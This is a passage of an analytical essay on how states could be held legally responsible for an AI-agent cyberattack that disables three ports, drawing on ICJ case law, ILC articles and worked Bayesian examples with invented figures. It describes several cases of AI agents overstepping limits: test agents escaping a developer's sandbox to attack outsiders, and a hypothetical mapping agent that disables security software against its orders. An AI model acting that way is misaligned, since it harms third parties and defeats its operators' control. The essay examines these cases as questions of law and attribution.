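In Bosnia's case against Serbia at the International Court of Justice (2007), Bosnia argued for the civil standard of proof because it was alleging the breach of a treaty, while Serbia argued that such a serious charge required proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence both that genocide had taken place and that it was attributable to Serbia. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". The second wording sounds somewhat less strict, and Serbia lost only on its failures to prevent and to punish.

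It is unclear whether an attack on ports would need fully conclusive proof, which the Court reserves for charges of exceptional gravity. The Court put the alleged plot to mine the Corfu Channel in that category, so an attack that killed people might well qualify.

The 2007 judgment also shows how the Court weighs evidence. The Court is cautious about material that comes from a single source or that a party prepared for the case. It prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and pays special attention to admissions that hurt whoever makes them. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion would rate highly under these criteria. The American charges over Sony would carry little weight, because the Court gave none to the mere fact that an international tribunal's prosecutor had included a charge in an indictment. It did treat the tribunal's findings after a full trial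 as highly persuasive.

In May 2026, *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) described these rules as designed in a way that makes findings of genocide rare. Six months later, the Court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. It was the first time the Court had held a state directly responsible for committing genocide (Trapp, *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*, 2026). So the standard can be met. The judges had a lot of evidence, including reports by two UN investigative bodies. The Court assesses the weight of those reports at length in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (International Court of Justice, 2026).

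*The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026) reports that the judges agreed that an intent to destroy the group had to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but disagreed about which inferences were reasonable. Klamberg wants courts to ask whether the evidence supports each alternative inference and whether that alternative rules out the accusation. *Gambia v. Myanmar* (Cohen and Shany, 2026) objects that the ruling makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

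That objection mostly concerns the definition of genocide, but Klamberg's test would suit the port case. Even if criminals did it, China might still have been involved, since a gang can work for a state. But if a third state imitated China, then China was not involved, so an accuser would have to show that the evidence for imitation is too weak to make that explanation reasonable.

### Whether an accuser must show its evidence

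In 2015, a UN group of government experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed on voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under one of these norms, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including its wider context and the difficulty of attribution. In their report's section on international law, the experts added that states should substantiate accusations that another state committed wrongful acts. They also warned that an attack's apparent origin in a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. A second group repeated these points in 2021 and listed factors to consider, such as the technical features of an incident, its scale, and consultations between the states concerned.

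Neither group specified who should see the evidence or how much of it. The American government has held since 2016 that no rule of international law obliges a state to reveal its evidence before it responds, and Britain's attorney general took the same view in 2018. Russia and China tend to answer accusations by demanding proof, and Russian officials often cite the experts' sentence about substantiation.

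The Americans and British have the better reading of the text, because "should" in a non-binding report does not create a duty. Their position also protects sources, though withholding evidence damages credibility, as it did for the FBI in the Sony case. A state that does not publish its evidence can still share it in other ways, such as showing it to the accused government or to a few neutral ones. To win at the International Court of Justice, however, a state has to submit evidence the judges can examine.

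### The port case in numbers

Bayes' rule is the formula for how much a clue should change a probability. Investigators start with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior. They multiply each prior by the likelihood, the chance of finding the clue if that hypothesis were true. Then they divide each product by the sum of the products so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

All the figures in this calculation are invented. The last three columns are likelihoods.

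| Hypothesis | Prior | Chinese text | Match to a Chinese open-weight model | Server tied to a Chinese state unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese state | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Criminals | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| American developer's test agents | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Third state imitating China | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.05 |

For the Chinese state and the Chinese text, the product is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The four products add up to 0.3225, and 0.075 / 0.3225 is about 23%. The investigators then use the new probabilities as the priors for the next clue.

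| Hypothesis | At the start | After the text | After the model match | After the server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese state | 25% | 23% | 25% | 79% |
| Criminals | 40% | 37% | 35% | 5% |
| American developer's test agents | 15% | 2% | under 0.1% | almost 0 |
| Third state imitating China | 20% | 37% | 40% | 16% |

The Chinese text makes a Chinese operation slightly less likely, because an imitator is twice as likely to leave such text as a real Chinese agency. The model match barely helps distinguish among the three hypotheses that involve the same model. After both clues, the probability that the Chinese state was responsible is back to its initial value of about 25%, though a newspaper might well report the clues as pointing to Beijing.

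The two clues nearly rule out the American developer. This depends on the 0.02 figure, which assumes that the test can distinguish the Chinese model from an American model whose outputs the Chinese model may have learned from. But even if the figure were 0.2, the probability of the American hypothesis would stay below 1%.

Most of the case against China rests on the server. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on how likely an imitator is to have taken over a Chinese unit's server, as Turla took over an Iranian group's. If that likelihood is 0.20 instead of 0.05, the final probability is 54% for China and 43% for the imitator. Investigators should therefore spend much of their time on how well the unit protected the server and who else had access to it.

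The Tallinn Manual, a guide by legal experts to international law in cyberspace, calls an operation's origin in a government's infrastructure "usually insufficient evidence" for blaming that government. Malik and colleagues conclude from this that several independent clues, none sufficient alone, should point to the same state. In the port case, the server is the only clue that clearly favours a Chinese operation over an imitation.

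An American analyst could call Chinese responsibility "likely" at a probability of 79%, which would also meet the standard of proof in a civil court if the judge accepted the inputs. It would fall short of the standards used in criminal courts and at the International Court of Justice, since a 16% chance that another state did it leaves a reasonable alternative. The investigators could be much surer that some state was behind the attack, because the probabilities of the two state hypotheses add up to 95%.

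#### Why rival governments can still disagree

Suppose the US government starts with a 60% probability that China did it, and a government friendlier to China starts with 5%. Both keep the other three hypotheses in their original proportions and accept all the likelihoods. After the same three clues, the US government reaches about 94%, while the other government reaches 37% and considers an imitator more likely, at 47%.

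Neither government has made a mistake. For both, the evidence multiplies the odds of Chinese guilt (the chance that China did it divided by the chance that it didn't) by about 11, but their priors were so far apart that they still disagree. Either prior might be unreasonable, but showing that would require an argument about China's past conduct, which the port investigation can't settle.

More evidence would help if both governments believed it. Suppose Washington reports an intercepted call in which a Chinese officer discusses the attack, and the probability of such a report is 0.3 if China is guilty and 0.001 if it is innocent, a ratio of 300. The report would raise the friendlier government's estimate that China is guilty from 37% to over 99%. But if that government sees a 5% chance that Washington would invent an intercept when it had no real one, the ratio falls to less than 7 and the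 estimate rises to only about 79%. The fear of invention limits the effect of any intercept, however damning. Evidence that the other side can check for itself, like Kaspersky's test of the Olympic Destroyer header, avoids this limit.

### Counting the same clue twice

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if the clues are independent under each hypothesis. Suppose a security company and an intelligence agency both report that the server belongs to a Chinese unit, but both rely on the same registration record. If the record is a forgery, both reports are wrong. An investigator who treats the reports as two clues multiplies by the server's likelihoods twice, which raises the probability for China from 79% to 97%. The same error would raise the friendlier government's estimate from 37% to 85%.

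Governments and companies cite one another, so it is easy to count the same evidence more than once by accident. For example, five countries may name the same Russian unit when four of them are relying on the fifth's intercepts. The FBI's third reason in the Sony case had a similar weakness because it rested on an earlier attribution. The International Court of Justice's caution about single-source material is partly a protection against this error.

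Clues can also be partly dependent. A Chinese model may be more likely to write Chinese, so once investigators know which model ran, the Chinese text is less surprising under every hypothesis that involves that model. The correct likelihood for the second clue is the chance of finding it given the first. Investigators will have to estimate this roughly, but they should at least trace each report to its original source before multiplying likelihoods.

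### Whether a refusal proves guilt

Suppose the three countries ask China for the unit's records and China refuses. It is tempting to treat this as a confession. But assume, again with invented figures, that a guilty government would refuse 95% of the time and an innocent one 80% of the time, because it too has military secrets and doesn't want to set a precedent. The refusal multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. China goes from 79% to 82%. (That happens to take it from "likely" to "very likely" on the American scale, which is a good reason not to make too much of the words.)

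Agreeing to an inspection would be far more informative. If 5% of guilty governments would agree, compared with 20% of innocent ones, agreement would cut the odds of guilt to a quarter of their previous value, and the probability that China was responsible would drop from 79% to 48%. These figures assume that inspectors get real access, since a guilty government would readily agree to a staged visit.

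Refusing an inspection would be much stronger evidence of guilt if innocent governments seldom refused. If only 20% of them did, a refusal would multiply the odds by 4.75 and raise the probability that China was responsible to about 95%. This is a reason to use inspection methods that reveal very little, such as a test of whether a recovered text came from a particular set of weights, because an innocent government would have less to lose by agreeing.

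The International Court of Justice has been reluctant to draw conclusions from a state's refusal to produce evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from this that differed from what the events showed. In the Bosnian case, Serbia blacked out parts of its Supreme Defence Council's papers. Bosnia asked the Court to reverse the burden of proof, but the Court left it with Bosnia and did not demand the full papers, observing that Bosnia had extensive evidence from elsewhere. The Court only noted Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions.

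The Court therefore gave Britain only limited freedom to infer Albania's knowledge. It let Britain prove that knowledge indirectly, and then found facts that would have been very surprising if Albania had known nothing. It did not assume that Albania must be hiding something because it controlled the evidence. In the port case, the same approach would let the three countries rely on the server, payment records and the unit's past behaviour without any document from inside China. They would still need enough of such evidence to exclude the imitator.

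A refusal to share records should arguably count against a party more than it would as evidence alone, because every guilty party will refuse if there is no penalty. For this reason, many domestic courts let a jury assume that documents a party destroyed would have hurt its case. Applying the same rule to states would pressure innocent governments to reveal real secrets, and a rival could make accusations just to obtain them. A milder rule seems better, requiring a government that withholds records to offer some other way to check its denial.

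### A higher standard for harsher responses

Governments need more certainty for some actions than for others. Shany and Schmitt note that international law has different standards of proof for different purposes. Lin (2016) argues in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that the kind of attribution that matters depends on the decision-maker's goal. Kuehn (2023), in *Whodunit in Cyberspace*, considers high confidence necessary to hold attackers accountable effectively.

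A simple calculation supports requiring stronger evidence for more severe responses. Let *W* be the harm done by responding against an innocent state and *F* the harm done by failing to respond against a guilty one. Responding is better on average if the probability of guilt is above *W* / (*W* + *F*). For a formal request for records, *W* might be a ninth of *F*, which gives a threshold of 10%. Sanctioning an innocent state might do three times as much harm as failing to sanction a guilty one, which gives 75%. If a missile strike on an innocent state would do nineteen times as much harm as failing to strike a guilty one, the threshold is 95%. With these invented ratios, a government that put the probability of guilt at 79% could impose sanctions but not launch a strike, and Washington, at 94%, would also fall just short of the threshold for a strike.

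The same formula can also support a threshold well below 95%, because *F* also grows with the danger of the attack. If the agents are still spreading and only a strike on their servers would stop them, doing nothing could be harmful enough to lower the threshold that far. A government might then be right to use force on evidence that it would consider too weak after the emergency had passed. This is troubling because people judge evidence worst in emergencies, and AI agents may leave them only hours to decide.

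A high standard also benefits careful attackers, who can avoid a serious response by leaving each victim with evidence that falls just short of the standard. No one enforces the standard, so a government that has already decided on sanctions can ask its analysts to call their confidence high. To make this harder, analysts could record their probability estimate and the evidence behind it before ministers discuss the response.

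The case for a rising standard is strongest where the response is irreversible. Governments can't undo a strike, but they can lift sanctions and apologise for an accusation, although few do. For the mildest responses, the threshold should be low enough that governments act while the logs still exist. At 25%, before anyone had found the server, the three countries would already have had good reason to ask both Beijing and the Chinese developer for records. The Corfu Channel judgment gives such requests some legal support when there are signs that an attack came from a state's territory. The Court held that other states may ask that state for an explanation, and that it can't simply reply that it knows nothing.

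## When a company's or a machine's conduct counts as a state's

Even if the investigators can prove whose agents disabled the ports, the three countries can hold a government responsible only if the law treats the attack as that government's own act, or if the government broke a duty to prevent it.

The main rules are in a set of articles by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop the conduct and make good the damage. The injured state may also take countermeasures, which are steps short of force that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a trade agreement.

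Legal attribution to a state is narrower than establishing who is behind an incident. Investigators can be certain that a company's agents attacked a port, and a court can still find that the attack does not count as any state's conduct.

### Who acts for a state

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the state's conduct, whatever the organ's rank or function. This applies whether an official or a program carried out the last step. A laboratory inside a defence ministry is an organ, but one called a "national laboratory" may not be, since a contractor runs Los Alamos for the US Department of Energy.

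Article 5 covers bodies that the law gives public powers even though they are not state organs, such as a private company that runs a prison. If a law licensed an AI company to shut down criminals' servers, whatever its agents did in that work would count as the state's conduct, but the company's other business would not.

Article 7 applies to organs and these empowered bodies when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible for two officers who shot a Frenchman after he refused to give them money. A defence ministry therefore can't escape responsibility by showing that its agent ignored an instruction to only observe.

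Under Article 8, a private party's conduct counts as a state's if the party acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A contractor whom a ministry tells to break into a port's network therefore acts for the state. But according to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party does not generally take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. If a ministry hires a company to test the ministry's own network and the company's agents get into a foreign port's network, Article 8 probably doesn't attribute the intrusion to the state unless the ministry controlled the operation. Article 7 would attribute it to the state if the ministry's own staff had run the same agents, which gives governments a legal reason to outsource their riskiest AI work.

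Under Article 11, a state can also adopt someone else's conduct as its own after the fact. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it, and the International Court of Justice held that the occupation had become an act of the state. Praise alone is not enough, but a government that took over a gang's access to the ports and demanded concessions for restoring them would probably have adopted the attack.

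| Who ran the agents | Organ or public powers (4, 5) | Acts beyond authority (7) | Instructions, direction or control (8) | Later adoption (11) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State laboratory | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Subsidised private developer | Only when using public powers | Only when using public powers | Only if the state directs the operation | Possible |
| Contractor | Only when using public powers | Only when using public powers | Yes, for what the state ordered or controlled | Possible |
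| Unaffiliated user of an open-weight model | No | No | Only if the state recruits the user | Possible |

The nationality of the model's developer doesn't matter in any of these cases. A government that gives another government a hacking agent can be responsible for its help under Article 16, but only if it knows what the recipient will do with the agent. Letting a company publish weights for anyone to download falls far short of that standard.

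### Two tests of control

In the early 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped them choose targets and plan operations. In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that even this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

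The same judgment did hold the United States responsible for mines laid in Nicaraguan ports in early 1984. The CIA paid or instructed the people who laid them, and American agents supervised the work.

In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. To decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, it asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb army. Under this test, the state must help plan and supervise military operations as well as provide money and equipment, but it doesn't have to order each operation. The tribunal found that Yugoslavia had such control.

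Eight years later the International Court of Justice considered the same army's massacre at Srebrenica. It found that Serbia did not have effective control of the operation, and rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility because the test would make states responsible for groups too loosely connected to them. The two courts therefore reached different conclusions about whether Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb army, but their rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the events were three years apart and the tribunal was judging individuals. The International Law Commission had already made the second point when it compared the Tadić and Nicaragua rulings.

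The two tests would also give different results for a variant of the port attack. Suppose a ministry pays an organised gang, supplies its agents and helps plan a campaign against foreign shipping, but the gang picks the three ports by itself. The attack would count as the state's under the overall control test, but under the effective control test it would count only if someone could show that the ministry directed that particular operation.

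Kalandarishvili-Mueller prefers the overall control test for deciding whether a foreign state's support for rebels has made a civil war international. She considers it a more realistic standard of evidence and thinks it makes it harder for states to escape responsibility. Both reasons apply to AI incidents, since investigators are more likely to find payments and shared tools than an order. But overall control would also make a sponsor responsible for attacks it had tried to stop. The Tadić ruling also limited the test to organised groups with a hierarchy, so it wouldn't cover a lone contractor, however many AI agents he ran. For now, the International Court of Justice would apply the effective control test to a government.

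### The argument that nobody is responsible

Some lawyers think that autonomous systems create a "responsibility gap", in which serious harm occurs but nobody answers for it. Applied to states, the argument goes as follows:

1. A state can act only through human beings.
2. A breach of international law is therefore the state's only if a human act or omission caused it.
3. An autonomous agent chose the harmful act. Nobody ordered it or foresaw it, and nobody could have stopped it in time.
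4. So no human act or omission caused the breach.
5. The agent is neither a person nor an organ, so it has no conduct of its own that the law could attribute to a state.
6. So no state is responsible.

The premise that states act through people has good support in the Commission's articles, which refer throughout to persons, groups and entities made up of people. But people decided to deploy the agent, gave it its tools, set its limits and judged that it had passed enough tests, so it is wrong to infer that no human act caused the agent's act just because nobody ordered it. An air defence system in automatic mode can leave its operator only seconds to intervene, so the conduct of the commanders who chose to switch it on and set the limits within which it fires matters most. As operators lose control, responsibility depends more on the people who bought, approved and deployed the system.

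*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) reports that a few scholars would attribute a fully autonomous machine's conduct to a state only if the state had direct and effective control of it. They borrow this test from the rules for private groups. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) responds that when a military cyber command fields the system, Article 4 applies and the control test isn't needed.

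Pacholska uses an invented case to show what remains difficult. An automated gun system guards a military base near a front line. Villagers fleeing an attack run towards the base at night, carrying machetes to protect themselves, and don't respond to warnings. In one version, sentries mistake them for attackers and the commander approves the system's suggestion to fire. In the other, the system fires without human approval. In both versions, the attack is attributable to the state that fielded the system. The difficulty is in establishing a breach, because it is uncertain whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates the rule against attacking civilians. That uncertainty predates AI and arises even when a person makes the decision.

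For future systems that can rewrite their own rules of operation, Pacholska suggests treating the machine itself as an agent of the state, much like one of its organs. Article 7 would then presumably cover the machine's conduct even when it contravened its instructions. But this comes close to giving machines legal personality, and it seems unnecessary as long as somebody decides to deploy them.

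A government might instead plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to meet its obligations. Article 23 rules out this defence if the state helped cause the event or had assumed the risk of it. A state that knowingly deploys an unpredictable agent has arguably done both.

This reasoning works well when a state deployed the agent. When a private developer deployed it, the people who made the decisions worked for a company, and their choices are no more attributable to the state than those of any other company. This does leave a gap in attribution, but it is due more to the role of private companies than to the agent's autonomy.

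### Due diligence

A state can also be responsible for harm it did not cause itself. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for damage that fumes from a privately owned smelter had done to land in Washington State. Lawyers call the care a state owes in such matters "due diligence".

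A state's duty to prevent harm is a duty to make a reasonable effort, so harm alone doesn't prove a breach. In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice required Serbia to use the means reasonably available to it once it knew, or should have known, of a serious risk of genocide. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill in Uruguay, the Court held that a state must have suitable rules and take care to enforce them. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea added in 2011 that the standard is stricter for riskier activities and can change as knowledge improves.

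For a state that hosts a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, due diligence might plausibly require:

- rules on isolating dangerous tests, and officials able to check that developers follow them
- a way for the government to hear quickly of an escape, for which reporting laws are a start
- the power to make a company stop its agents and preserve its logs
- prompt warnings to other countries whose systems the agents may have reached

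The government would not have to guarantee that no agent ever escapes, and it doesn't automatically know what a company on its territory knows. But since the Hugging Face intrusion became public, no government with a frontier developer on its territory can credibly claim not to know that test agents can escape and attack outsiders. If American test agents disabled the three ports now, the US government would struggle to call the attack unforeseeable.

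States disagree about how much of this list is binding law. France and the Netherlands accept due diligence as an obligation in cyberspace, while Britain and Israel have doubted that state practice yet supports a binding rule. The majority view in the Tallinn Manual is that a state must act against a harmful operation it knows about but need not look for threats in advance. On that view, the United States would owe the three countries a quick shutdown but not safety rules adopted in advance. The International Law Commission's separate 2001 articles on hazardous activities do call for prior authorisation and risk assessment, but they cover only harm through physical consequences, and it is doubtful that disabled port software qualifies.

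A state can also win its case and receive no compensation. Bosnia received none for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because it could not show that proper efforts would have averted it. The three countries would have the same difficulty proving that proper efforts would have helped if the agents had done their damage within an hour.

With an open-weight model, the duty would fall mainly on the state where the user runs it, since the developer's government can't recall the weights. The May 2021 attack that shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, shows how this works, although it didn't involve AI. Nayak and colleagues exclude it from their list of state operations because a criminal affiliate was behind it. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with the hackers on its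 territory.

### An agent that nobody ordered to attack

The three levels at which Malik and colleagues assess responsibility make up what they call the Tripartite Attribution Framework. Each level has its own test:

- **Technical:** forensic evidence shows that a system under a state's effective control carried out the operation.
- **Operational:** a deployment record identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system.
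- **Command:** the commander who authorised it knew, or should have known, what category of acts it would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use.

Suppose a military cyber unit sends an agent to map the three ports' software, with orders to change nothing. The agent disables the security software because it can work faster without it, and the cargo system goes down too.

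Good forensic evidence would satisfy the technical test, and a deployment record would satisfy the operational one, though outsiders might never see it. The command test would probably not be met unless the agent had done something similar before. Malik and colleagues cite the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2004 ruling in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat commander, which held that knowing of some risk, however low, was not enough to convict him. The "should have known" standard in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, is broader. Even so, an agent acting at machine speed may give its commander no warning, in which case the state would be responsible for the attack without any individual being guilty of a crime.

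The framework usefully separates these two results, but it requires more proof than the law of state responsibility does. Under Articles 4 and 7, proof that some organ of the state ran the agent is enough. If a court also required a deployment record, a state could protect itself by withholding the record. The command test is limited by Article 28, which applies only to crimes such as genocide and war crimes. A peacetime attack on cargo software would rarely be one.

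If the agents had escaped from an American developer's test, the framework would fail at the technical level. The developer might be able to identify the exact model from its logs, but no state would have controlled it. The United States could be held responsible only for failing to exercise due diligence.

Nayak and colleagues propose treaty wording that would make a state responsible for harm that an autonomous system causes "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", whether or not a person chose the target. The state could avoid responsibility by proving both that it had enough human control over the system and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. They measure human control with a weighted score for how well the state can understand, predict, override, interrupt and audit the system. None of the eleven past operations they scored came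 close to their threshold for enough control, although the weights and threshold are only illustrative.

This wording would be worse than the existing rule in the mapping agent's case. The agent was ordered to change nothing, so the damage fell outside its authorisation. Article 7 already covers such damage, but the new rule wouldn't.

### Whether an accident can be a use of force

If the mapping agent's conduct counts as the state's, the three countries still have to say which obligation the state breached. The most serious possibility is a breach of Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans the threat or use of force between states. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) examines whether a state can violate that article through an AI system that does something nobody intended.

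Most writers on the subject think the ban requires intention. Buchan distinguishes three versions of this view. The strictest requires the state to hit the target it meant to hit. The most common requires it to mean to use force against the country it hits, even if it hits the wrong target there. The loosest requires only that it mean to use force against somebody, so a stray missile that lands in a third country also counts. The mapping agent would not violate the ban under any version, because its operators never meant to use force.

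Buchan rejects all three. He asks instead whether the state's operation caused the force, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the operation and that a reasonable state would have expected the harm. He points out that Australia and New Zealand judge cyber operations by their "intended or reasonably expected" effects, and that the African Union uses similar language.

Buchan's historical evidence is weaker. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an outdated map. China called this a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". Supporters of an intention requirement reply that China never specifically invoked the ban on force, as Buchan acknowledges. The incident can support either side, so his case depends mostly on the recent statements and on the consequences of requiring intention. Those consequences are a good argument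 for his view, because the requirement would reward states for deploying systems they don't understand.

Buchan also discusses software that a state sends to copy data but that instead deletes data or shuts down networks on its own. He believed the technology was not yet that advanced, but the Hugging Face intrusion suggests that it now is. He argues that a state should not deploy a system unless it is reasonably confident about what the system will do. If it deploys one anyway, it should be held responsible for any force that results, because a reasonable state would have foreseen the possibility.

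Few states could honestly claim such confidence about a capable hacking agent today, so the rule would make most of them responsible for almost everything the agent does. Buchan insists that he is not proposing a negligence test, since even a careful state would be responsible for harm it should have expected. But several of his examples depend on whether the state had trained and tested the system adequately, so a court might find it hard to distinguish his test from negligence.

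It is also unclear whether the port attack involved "force". Buchan accepts that disabling computer systems can qualify if the effects are serious enough, but he excludes operations whose effects are only economic. Idle cranes and queueing ships are somewhere between the two. The case for calling the attack force would be much stronger if hospitals ran out of medicines because of the delay.

Even an unlawful use of force doesn't always entitle the victim to strike back, because self-defence requires an "armed attack". When the United States claimed self-defence for destroying Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s, the International Court of Justice considered, among other things, whether Iran had aimed its alleged attacks specifically at the United States. On that approach, if a military agent caused an accident, the three countries could demand compensation but would have no right to bomb the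 unit that launched the agent.

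## The disputed origin of COVID-19 and the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

The law of state responsibility is of little use unless investigators can find out what happened, and the suspected state may control most of the evidence. Investigators have faced this problem with two disease outbreaks. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where a military plant produced anthrax. In December 2019 COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a laboratory that specialises in similar viruses. Outsiders took fifteen years to establish the source of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and the origin of COVID-19 is still unknown.

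### Sverdlovsk: tainted meat or a missing filter

In April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mostly affects livestock. Compound 19, a military plant, was just north of them. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that workers there had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and that the machines then ran as usual for several hours. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

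The US government asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980. An accident at a weapons plant would have meant that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty that bans biological weapons. Moscow replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals.

Some Western scientists came to find the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat credible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons. Livestock in the region did get anthrax. Doctors also thought that people who inhaled the spores would fall ill within days, but new cases had appeared for about six weeks, as might happen if contaminated meat was still in circulation. In 1988 three Soviet doctors toured the United States and showed photographs of victims' damaged intestines. The photographs may well have been genuine even if the victims had inhaled the spores, because bacteria that enter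 through the lungs can reach the intestines through the blood. But the Soviet side had chosen what to show, and nobody in the audience could examine the lungs.

Better evidence came out after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden notes and tissue from 42 autopsies. In 1993 they and their colleagues reported that all 42 victims had the kind of chest damage that inhaled spores cause. By then, President Boris Yeltsin, who had run the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk in 1979, had blamed the military.

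Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. Their study, which *Science* published in 1994, had four main steps:

1. They compiled a list of victims from gravestones and from an official list of families who were due compensation.
2. They asked survivors and relatives where each victim had lived and worked, and where they had spent their days in early April 1979.
3. They marked these places on a map.
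4. They compared the map with the wind records of the city's airport.

Investigators could establish the whereabouts of 66 victims, and 57 of them had been in a narrow strip that ran from the compound to the city's edge about four kilometres south. Some did not live or work in the strip but had attended military reserve classes there in the week of Monday 2 April. Sheep and cows had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown along that line on the Monday, shortly before the first people fell ill.

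Tainted meat is very unlikely to have produced that pattern. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so each victim's location is evidence of where the spores were. The map was also very hard to fake, since a forger would have had to change gravestones, an airport's weather records and the memories of dozens of families. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* later added some support, reporting DNA results from the hidden tissue that are consistent with claims that the Soviet Union had turned the strain into a weapon.

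Meselson was wrong in the 1980s because he relied on evidence selected by the suspect, the Soviet government. He was able to correct himself because that government, which had controlled the rest of the evidence, collapsed, an event investigators cannot plan for.

### Two explanations for COVID-19

According to the market hypothesis, a bat virus infected other animals, traders brought them to the Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan, and people caught the virus there. SARS, a related disease, had reached people through animal markets in southern China in 2002. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by its scientific advisory group SAGO, reports that 14 of 18 animals tested at one such market carried the SARS virus. *Animal sales from Wuhan wet markets immediately prior to the COVID-19 pandemic* documents that Wuhan's traders sold 38 species of live animals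 between 2017 and 2019, including raccoon dogs and palm civets, which can catch the COVID-19 virus.

But nobody has found an infected animal. Chinese officials tested 457 animals in and around the Huanan market, and all were negative. The tests covered few of the susceptible species, and SAGO thinks many animals were probably already gone when officials closed and disinfected the market on 1 January 2020.

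The laboratory hypothesis is that a researcher caught the virus while collecting samples from bats or working in a laboratory, possibly on a modified virus. The Wuhan Institute of Virology is a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2018 it was a partner in a grant proposal to insert furin cleavage sites, which help a virus enter human cells, into such viruses. An American defence agency rejected the proposal. The COVID-19 virus has a furin cleavage site, and its closest known relatives don't.

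Furin cleavage sites have evolved naturally in more distant coronaviruses, though, and there is no public evidence that any Wuhan laboratory had the COVID-19 virus before the outbreak. The closest relative that the Wuhan Institute of Virology has disclosed differs from the COVID-19 virus by nearly 1,200 of about 30,000 genetic letters, far too many for it to be a direct ancestor. *A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses* adds that none of the 174 patients known from December 2019 was a scientist who worked on bat coronaviruses, although that list is almost certainly incomplete.

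### The joint study of 2021

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), asked for a search for the virus's "zoonotic source", meaning an animal one. WHO (2020) set out the terms that WHO and Beijing had agreed in July for the Chinese part of this search. Under the terms, the search would not exclude any hypothesis, but the listed studies dealt with hospital records, death registers, stored blood, sewage, and the market's animals and suppliers. The terms mentioned laboratory workers as one of several groups whose stored blood might be worth testing. The Peninsula reported that the United States criticised the terms that November and called for a "transparent and inclusive" inquiry.

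WHO chose the international scientists, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *WHO calls for further studies, data on origin of SARS-CoV-2 virus*. One was Peter Daszak, whose organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, had passed American grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. He knew the subject well but also had a stake in the answer, as critics of the study still point out.

The scientists arrived in January 2021, almost six months after the terms of their study were set. WHO's *Press briefing by the international team* (2021) describes their 28 days in China, which included only two weeks of joint work in person. They received some raw data and some results that Chinese researchers had already produced. For instance, Chinese staff had searched more than 76,000 medical records from the months before the outbreak and found no earlier cases of COVID-19. SAGO later objected that the search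 defined the disease so strictly that it would inevitably have missed milder cases.

Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, told Reuters that the team had asked for raw data on the 174 December patients and received only a summary. Peter Ben Embarek, the team's leader, explained at the briefing that Chinese privacy law restricted what outsiders could see, and that most countries have similar laws. He was right, but the team did not need patients' names.

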